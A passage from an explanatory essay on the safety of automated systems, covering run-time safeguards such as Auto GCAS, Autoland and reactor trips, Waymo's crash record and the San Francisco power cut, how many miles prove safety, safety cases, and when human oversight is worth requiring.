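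If the car brakes at a rate u, then dh/dt = −v + vu/6, and the condition becomes

u ≥ 6(1 − αh/v)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 15 metres per second, the safeguard allows the following:

| Distance to obstacle | h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 48.75 m | 30 | Accelerate by up to 6 m/s² |
| 33.75 m | 15 | Hold its speed or brake |
| 26.25 m | 7.5 | Brake by at least 3 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 | Brake by at least 6 m/s² |

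At each moment, the safeguard passes on the permitted command closest to the one the complex controller requested. The guarantee holds only if the plant can always carry out some permitted command. In the last row, the required braking on the wet road is 6 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s².

*Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) tests another way to constrain a learned component, using Astrobee, a robot that floats around inside the station. A neural network proposed a path, and a conventional optimisation program revised it until it met the safety constraints, so a poor proposal would take longer to revise but would not override the constraints. On routes with obstacles like those in its training, the network halved the number of rounds the optimiser needed. The experiment is good evidence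 that a learned program can help a robot while a conventional program enforces the safety constraints. It is weaker evidence for fast vehicles, because Astrobee moves slowly and can stop almost anywhere.

### Pulling a fighter jet away from the ground

The unverified controller can also be a human. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects F-16 pilots, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occurred when a pilot flew an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

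The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override a recovery or switch the system off.

In one case, a student pilot passed out and the aircraft dived from about 17,000 feet. The instructor supervising from another aircraft noticed and understood the problem, but had no control over the student's aircraft and could only radio the student to pull up. Fighter Sweep reports that the automatic safeguard began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

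NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will equip its F-16s with an American system for preventing collisions with the ground. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division told a conference that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's web page gives the same figures for the period since the US Air Force introduced it in 2014. These figures are strong evidence that the system saves lives, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would otherwise have little chance of surviving. But they don't show how many crashes the system failed to prevent.

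The designers of an automatic collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot's mission (Skoog, 2009, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*). This order makes sense for a safeguard that pilots can switch off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it was free of false alarms.

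The engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit, to find out when an automatic recovery would annoy them. The system must act after that moment but before it is too late to clear the ground. The engineers called the time between these two moments the nuisance budget. They measured it in seconds because a safe distance depends on the aircraft's speed and the steepness of its dive.

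One pilot told Fighter Sweep of three nuisance recoveries in 1,000 hours, though this is not a fleet-wide rate. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in flight tests that ended in 2010.

Pilots might respond to Auto-GCAS's protection by flying more dangerously. The system shows two arrows that move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Lyons and colleagues, 2017) found that operational pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree, but warned that they could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. At that rate, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many near-collisions to cancel the benefit, but the rate might not apply to new and riskier kinds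 of flying.

### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland handles a longer emergency. If the pilot of a small aircraft can't continue, the system can choose an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself.

Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft had its Autoland system. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. Autoland started automatically and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

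Both pilots were conscious. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* adds that they monitored it throughout and left it on because the flying conditions were complex. The landing is good evidence that Autoland can fly a real aircraft to a real airport during an emergency. It doesn't show what would have happened without a crew, because the pilots could have taken over if the system had made a mistake.

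### Tripping a reactor

A nuclear reactor's trip system compares readings such as neutron level, pressure and coolant temperature with fixed limits. When a reading crosses its limit, the system inserts control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods up, so the rods also fall if the power fails.

Designers of nuclear plants commonly assume that operators will take no useful action during the first 10 to 30 minutes of a serious accident, so the trip system and emergency cooling must work without them during that time. Auto GCAS, by contrast, gives the pilot as long as possible to act before it intervenes.

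The difference comes from how much harm a false alarm does. An unnecessary trip loses the plant's owner some electricity sales and puts some strain on the equipment, while an unnecessary 5 g pull-up could ruin an attack or expose the pilot to enemy fire. Designers can set a safeguard to act early when a false alarm does little harm.

### Hazards that the monitor can't measure

A monitor can guard only against a hazard that it can measure in time. The US Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. Neither can locate another aircraft, so the developers built a separate system to prevent midair collisions. The Cruise car in San Francisco had no reliable measurement showing that a person was underneath it.

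When a hazard can't be measured directly, designers can often measure something related to it. No sensor directly measures whether a pilot can still fly, but Autoland can respond to a loss of cabin pressure, which soon makes people pass out. This method can be wrong, as it was on the King Air flight, where the pressure fell but the pilots remained conscious. That error did little harm because landing early was sensible anyway.

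### When there is no simple way to be safe

Simplex needs a backup action that reliably leads to safety. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Auto GCAS instead makes the aircraft climb, which gives the pilot more time. Autoland has to complete an entire flight, so its backup controller is complex and engineers have much more to verify.

Stopping a system may also not be enough to make it safe. Just after a trip, a reactor still produces about 6–7% of its full-power heat from radioactive decay, which is around 200 megawatts for a 3,000-megawatt reactor. The trip system worked at Three Mile Island, but much of the core still melted for lack of cooling water. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors tripped automatically when an earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed cut off the power for their cooling systems, and all three cores melted.

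One approach is to keep a safe plan ready at all times. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes designs that need no general proof about the backup controller, because the system can always revert to the latest trajectory it computed to be safe. Suppose a delivery drone has enough battery to fly 8 km, and its complex controller requests a 2 km leg that would end 7 km from the nearest landing site. The drone would then have only 6 km of range left, so the monitor rejects the leg and the drone follows its stored plan. This works for a low battery but doesn't help if a motor fails and the stored plan requires all the motors.

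### Shared sensors

If the monitor uses the same sensors as the controller, one bad reading can cause errors in both. The safeguard can then create a danger itself. On Qantas flight 72, for example, a function meant to prevent a stall pushed the nose down.

Skoog notes that Auto GCAS needs no additional sensors, which makes it cheaper to install but dependent on the aircraft's own navigation. Its designers therefore added integrity checks meant to block a recovery when the data are unreliable. This fits their rule of doing no harm first, but it leaves the pilot unprotected while the data are bad.

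Separate sensors are a better solution where there is room and money for them. Many reactors have four channels for each important reading and shut down when any two cross the limit. If each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, three or more will miss it, and the reactor will fail to shut down, about four times in a million. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, two or more will give one at the same time, and the reactor will shut down needlessly, about once in 1,700 cases.

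Both figures assume that the channels fail independently, but a failure in a part they share downstream can disable them all. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the automatic system correctly sent a trip signal, but both of the circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stuck. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. The manual control worked because it opened the breakers through a different mechanism. A person can therefore back up a safeguard as well as a controller, given enough time and a separate way to act.

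### Specifying the safe set

People still have to specify which states are safe, and they can get this wrong even in a simple setting. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) describe a design for driverless delivery vans in a depot in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*. A central computer sends each van its path, and the van must stop if it loses contact for more than 3 seconds. They justify this limit by saying that a van at 15 mph travels 10 metres in 3 seconds, which matches the range of its own sensors. At that speed, the van would actually travel about 20 metres, twice the range of its sensors.

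At 15 mph (6.7 metres per second), a van actually travels about 20 metres in 3 seconds and covers the first 10 metres in 1.5 seconds. With brakes that slow it by 6 m/s², it needs 3.7 metres to stop, so to stop within 10 metres it would have to start braking within about 0.9 seconds of losing contact. A monitor that enforced the 3-second limit perfectly would still act too late.

A second layer of safeguards in the design could catch this mistake. Each van has an obstacle detector that works independently of the central computer and applies the brakes when something is within stopping distance. Workers can also press emergency buttons that stop every vehicle within 10 metres. Several safeguards with different assumptions are safer than one, because a single wrong number is less likely to make them all fail.

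A limit is usually easier to specify than a goal. Specifying "stay above the ground" requires a map and a model of the aircraft, while fully specifying a good combat mission would take far more detail, which would change from day to day. This is the best reason to expect automatic safeguards to work even when nobody can verify the controller they constrain.

But a safety limit doesn't specify the machine's goal, so it can't reveal when the machine is safely doing the wrong thing. For example, a monitor that checked only for danger would not have stopped Deep Space 1's engine during the Remote Agent's deadlock. Engineers could add a maximum firing time, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

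## What does the safety record show, and how much evidence is enough?

Vehicles with no operator on board now carry passengers every day, so people can judge them by their safety records as well as their designs. Driverless metros have run for more than forty years. Driverless taxis are much newer and their task is harder, but they have covered hundreds of millions of miles.

### Driverless metros

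Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. By 2018 the public transport association UITP counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities. The engineers of these lines removed most of the uncertainty from the trains' surroundings, so the controller did not have to handle it. Tunnels and fences keep other traffic out, and many platforms have doors at the edge. The signalling system tracks every train and keeps it off any stretch of track that another train occupies, and a train with a problem can usually just stop.

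Serious accidents have been rare. In 1993 a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at its terminus and hit the buffers, injuring about 200 people. In 2019 a train in Yokohama set off backwards from its terminus and injured more than a dozen. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the rest of the system operated as if the motors had received it. In 2022 a passenger died on Shanghai's Line 15 after becoming trapped between the train and the platform doors.

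This record shows that a train can run safely without a driver if designers control what it will meet, which nobody can do for a taxi on a city street. It doesn't prove that removing the driver made metros safer, because most driverless lines are fairly new and have modern signalling, which would also protect a train with a driver.

### How many robotaxis are there?

The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles in about 20 cities, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, dominated the American market that year, and Baidu, WeRide and Pony.AI dominated the Chinese market.

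Waymo has by far the best-documented record because it publishes its driverless mileage. American companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and calculating a crash rate requires both.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. They counted only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police.

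Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025. According to Waymo's summary, the study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The running comparison on Waymo's website now covers almost five times as many miles. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on another study, which used insurance claims instead of police reports.

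| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Human baseline | Waymo's result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, to 2024 | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | Police reports, same urban areas | 68% fewer | 60–75% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Serious injury or death | Police reports, same cities | 85% fewer | 39–99% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | Police reports, same cities | 95% fewer | 85–99% |
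| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | The same, plus an estimate of unreported crashes | 82% fewer | 79–85% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Airbag opened in any vehicle | Police reports, same cities | 82% fewer | 77–85% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | Claims against local drivers | 92% fewer | 72–99% |

The intervals in the last four rows are approximate and are based on the number of events. For example, Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. A count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, which is 1% to 15% of 58.

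### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo's crash rate depends on which crashes are counted. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact with a driverless car, while human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. Teoh and colleagues found 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the federal reports, or about 7.4 per million miles. They read every report and judged that only 64 of the crashes were, or might be, worth reporting to the police. Counting all 372 would make Waymo look nearly twice as crash-prone as human drivers.

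That judgement is subjective, but Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 crashes were reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers found.

For injuries, Waymo does the opposite and raises the crash rate for human drivers, because American drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to about 74%.

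The choice of area matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the adjustment for unreported crashes and gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline in one analysis and 76% fewer in the other. These results differ less than the baselines do because the two analyses also count Waymo's crashes differently.

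For crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than human drivers'. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this. Among human drivers, injury crashes made up 53% of recorded crashes in the San Francisco area but only 29% in Phoenix, which is consistent with Californian police recording fewer minor crashes.

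Robotaxis also have an unusual advantage in injury comparisons because an empty car has no occupants to hurt. Of the 64 reportable Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often human and driverless crashes cause injury. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag figures show a similar reduction. This is a good reply, but the airbag figures don't show how large the injury reduction would be for occupied cars.

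Companies write their own crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to determine from these descriptions which car struck the other, then compared its answers with the separate record of where each car was hit. That record showed the automated car striking the other in 26 crashes, and the model reached the same answer in only 7 of them.

Jang therefore used the contact record to study rear-end crashes across all operators, an analysis that needs no mileage data. Among the more severe crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking could produce the same pattern by causing other drivers to hit driverless cars more often. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although that difference could be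 due to chance.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers in the same cities. They provide much less evidence about particular groups of road users or other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted only three reportable crashes with cyclists, which is consistent with anything from 62% fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many.

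### What is public about Tesla

Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. The IEA reports that the company has not yet gained Level 4 approval. Tesla also publishes crash rates for the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars, but those cars' drivers are supposed to prevent crashes, so the rates don't measure how the software would perform alone.

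Nobody has published a comparison for Tesla like the ones for Waymo. It would require the mileage driven in each city without an employee on board, and enough detail about each crash to judge how serious it was. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo released little or no mileage, and that some crash descriptions in the federal data were completely redacted. Waymo's results can't substitute for the missing data, though the gap doesn't show that a car is dangerous. Cruise's cars, for example, ran on many of the same streets as Waymo's until a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

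### People at a distance

Waymo's cars have no driver, but a car that can't interpret a scene can request help from a remote human agent, who advises it without continuously driving it.

Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The American staff include a team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

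The agents have limited control over the cars. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that a car can reject their suggestions. Some American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) to clear a traffic lane, but Waymo told Congress that they had done this only in training.

One agent can cover 43 cars only if the cars rarely need help. Seventy agents can give 4,200 minutes of help an hour, or 1.4 minutes for each of 3,000 cars. If the cars need more than that, a queue forms and keeps growing until demand drops. For example, if agents can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last in line will wait 15 minutes.

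### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but cars would sometimes ask a human agent to confirm it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had adopted these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came faster than agents could answer them. A Waymo manager testified that the cars coped fairly well at first and that the backlog built up towards evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

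Cars waiting for an answer stood at intersections and in traffic lanes, making 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. About 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, which averaged nearly two per car.

The stalled cars got in the way of emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with state regulators, gives this sequence:

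| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks the street for one of their units |
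| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher calling about the fire is still on hold, after at least eight minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of stranded cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent over two and a half hours on them. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. SFMTA adds that dispatchers had also struggled to get an effective response from the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, so both the city and Waymo had some warning of the problem.

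Stopping to ask for advice is a reasonable fallback for a single robotaxi, because traffic can get around it and an agent answers quickly. When hundreds of cars did this in the same few hours, traffic could not get around them and agents could not answer quickly. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each one separately. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

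Waymo has since begun telling its cars when there is a power cut, so that they ask for confirmation less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems. SFCTA reports that it declined to say how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would add capacity.

Reducing the number of questions from the cars should help in the next power cut. It may not help in an earthquake, which would raise different questions about cracked roads and fallen wires, and might also take down the phone network. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

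None of this affects Waymo's crash rate. A car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything adds nothing to the injury count, even if the delay harms the patient.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

People care most about deaths, but deaths are rare enough that even a very dangerous car could drive a long way without one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that distance.

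If a car causes deaths at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is

P = e^(−λm)

To be 95% confident that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, we want a distance that a car as deadly as they are would complete without a death only 5% of the time. Setting P to 0.05 gives

m = −ln(0.05) / λ

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the year that Kalra and Paddock used, so

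m = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the roughly 275 million miles needed to test their death rate against that of human drivers. The distance depends on the human rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts that rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, and at 1.4 the distance falls to 214 million miles.

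Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding about four million a week, so it should have passed the required 275 million in early July. But the formula behind that requirement applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A fair comparison has to count that death even though the Waymo did nothing wrong, because the human figures also include blameless drivers. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million.

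The national rate is also a poor match for a city taxi. On the kinds of street that Waymo used, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, based on figures from Teoh and colleagues. This is higher than the national rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car, which is also how analysts count robotaxi crashes. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The chance of one or none would be 1.7%, and the chance of two or fewer would be 6%, so the difference between one crash and two decides whether the result passes the usual 5% test. Waymo says that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

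Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. To measure its death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years at Waymo's present pace. A safer car would take even longer because deaths would be less frequent.

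The evidence on injuries is strong while the evidence on deaths remains thin, because injuries are common enough to compare with the human rate after far fewer miles. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car would need only about 800,000 miles without one to show a lower rate.

### When the software changes

The formula assumes that λ stays constant, but companies keep changing their software. Suppose a release stays in use for six weeks, during which the fleet drives 24 million miles. A release as deadly as human drivers would still have a 77% chance of completing those miles without a death. Injury crashes would provide more evidence. The fleet should have about 16 at Waymo's current rate and about 90 at the human rate, so a release with the human rate would be noticeable.

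Waymo pools data from all its software releases because splitting it would leave too little in each group, and points out that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. Researchers studying other car safety technology also pool their data. Pooled data can be used to measure how much harm the service has done so far. It is useful evidence about next month's software, or about a city with snow, only if the new conditions are similar enough to the old ones, and the crash data can't establish that.

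### Why testing can't reach the lowest failure rates

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had reached a harsher conclusion about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Designers of flight controls commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 34 years, and an error found near the end would mean correcting the software and starting again.

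Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to fit a curve to the failures found during debugging and extend it to predict the finished program's reliability, but this means extrapolating far beyond any failure rate that anyone has observed. The second is to run several separately written versions and use the majority output. The versions would hardly ever fail together if their failures were independent, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Showing by test that two versions almost never fail together takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

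Their argument is less of a problem for cars, because human drivers set a much lower standard of safety. At 25 mph, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 270 deaths per billion hours. A large fleet can gather useful evidence about a rate like that within a few years. But it has to do so on public roads, so somebody must decide, before that evidence exists, that the cars are safe enough to start.

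### Safety cases

That decision usually rests on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence. For robotaxis in a power cut, part of one might look like this:

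1. The service does not create unreasonable risk when traffic lights fail.
2. Each car crosses dark intersections safely. Simulations and past crossings support this.
3. A car that is unsure gets an answer before it obstructs traffic for long. Response times and staffing levels support this.
4. Emergency services can have any stopped car moved quickly. Drills with the fire department support this.

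Crash data can support the second claim but has little bearing on the other two, which turned out to be false in San Francisco. Once these claims are written down, people can ask what would happen if 829 cars needed a response on the same afternoon.

Waymo bases its claim to be safe enough on a safety case, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. The safety case lists possible hazards and sets criteria that each new release must meet before it carries passengers. If the criteria are good, this can cover new software in a way that miles driven on earlier versions can't.

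The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and find some. The usual example is the British air force's Nimrod. One of these aircraft had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved.

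Defenders reply that this was a bad safety case and that the method can be improved. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, for example, want people who write safety cases to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each. Independent reviewers can look for more. Companies can also attach a measurement to each claim and treat a bad reading as a sign that the argument has failed. San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on Waymo's hotline in June 2025, which would have been a bad reading for the fourth claim.

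This only partly answers Leveson, since a reviewer who depends on the company for work may not look very hard, and nobody can list a defeater that hasn't occurred to them. But relying on mileage alone is worse, because it would have led the Nimrod's owners to conclude that their aircraft was safe.

### Safer than whom?

The most common standard is the average human driver. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves modelled the choice between releasing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people and waiting until they are much safer. Releasing them early saved more lives in most scenarios, because human drivers keep causing fatal crashes during the wait. The head of the association of American state highway safety offices makes a similar point in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complaining that the public expects machines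 to be flawless but accepts what human drivers do.

Streetsblog calls the bar set by the average human driver "way too low". That average includes people who are drunk, texting or racing, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it doesn't by itself make a car "safe". They consider it fair to compare a car with either how people actually drive or how well a person could drive.

A stricter comparison, with sober and attentive drivers, is harder to make because nobody records how many miles such people drive. Waymo has simulated a driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard, but only to test its software in particular traffic conflicts. A partial substitute is its insurance study's comparison with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo's reduction in injury claims was 90% against those drivers and 92% against drivers overall.

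A stricter standard also requires more evidence. About 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, the rate for everyone else is about 0.76 deaths per 100 million miles, and the required failure-free distance rises from 275 million miles to about 390 million.

For injuries, the choice of standard hardly changes the conclusion about Waymo. If a sober, attentive driver had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than the sober driver's. The choice matters much more for a new company whose cars are only slightly safer than the average driver, and for deaths, where it is barely possible to show that cars meet even the lenient standard of the average driver.

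Average safety can also improve while some groups are hurt more often. A fleet could halve deaths among people in cars, double them among cyclists, and still save lives overall. Most people would want to know that before approving the fleet, so a reasonable standard would set separate limits for pedestrians and cyclists. It would also limit the harm a fleet can do at one time, because a fleet, unlike a single human driver, can stall at several hundred intersections on the same evening.

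## Where should a person still be required, and what do the rules say?

Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Yet American law still requires a brake pedal in an ordinary car, and European law requires two pilots in an airliner. Some of these rules remain only because nobody has rewritten them, but others exist for reasons that would apply even to a machine that outperformed people.

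### Reasons to keep a person in charge

One reason is responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians, nobody can fairly answer for it:

1. People can fight a war justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths.
2. The programmers can't, if they warned that the weapon might choose a wrong target.
3. The commander can't, because orders don't determine which targets the weapon chooses.
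4. The weapon can't, because punishing a machine is meaningless.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore unjust.

The third step of Sparrow's argument is the weakest. A commander who knows that a weapon picks a wrong target once in a hundred uses has chosen to take that risk and can answer for it. Legislators can also decide in advance who is responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in 2027, makes a company answerable for how its car drives itself. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences. Sparrow's argument therefore supports naming a responsible person or company, but they don't have to watch the machine.

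A person can also refuse to pass on a warning that seems wrong. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. A machine built to relay every high-confidence warning would have reported an attack.

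But people also overrule machines that are right. In July 2002, over southern Germany, an onboard collision-avoidance system told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a cargo jet that was descending as its own system had instructed. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules now require pilots to follow the system when it conflicts with the controller.

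Whether a power to refuse is worth having depends on the stakes. Suppose p is the chance that the machine's decision is a disastrous mistake, c is the chance that a person catches it, and L is the resulting loss if nobody does. The person wrongly blocks or delays a good decision with probability w, at a cost of B. When p is small, requiring the person's approval helps if

p × c × L > w × B

Suppose a computer opens the floodgates of a dam above a town, and an operator must approve each opening. If one opening in 1,000 is a mistake that would cost $1 billion, and the operator catches half of these, the approval saves an average of $500,000 per opening. If the operator also delays one proper opening in 100, at a cost of $10 million per delay, the average loss is $100,000, so the approval is worth requiring. In a flash flood, the operator might delay one opening in ten, and each delay might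 cost $1 billion because the dam overflows. The average loss is then $100 million, and requiring approval makes the town much less safe.

Irreversible harm justifies a human check only if waiting for the check is fairly safe. A nuclear launch justifies one, since a country whose forces can survive a first strike loses little by waiting. Waiting is not safe when a missile is about to hit a ship, because it could hit before a person approves shooting it down.

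The last reason to require a person is that people can notice problems nobody specified, as Deep Space 1's ground team did when the engine kept firing. Rule-writers can't list such problems in advance, but they can require the presence of someone who understands what the machine is for and can stop it. This argument, too, works only for problems that develop slowly enough for a person to intervene.

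### When the required person can't do the job

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds that most people can't do what the policies ask of them. People struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is and often override it at the wrong times. The policies also give officials and the public false assurance that somebody will catch the errors, so governments adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject. When errors do occur, the policies shift the blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the clerk who used it.

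Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. If it can't, it shouldn't rely on the overseer to make the algorithm acceptable.

Most of Green's evidence comes from decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where nobody may ever learn that the advice was wrong. A pilot usually finds out much sooner. But Green's demand for evidence also applies to machines, and Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS would not have met it.

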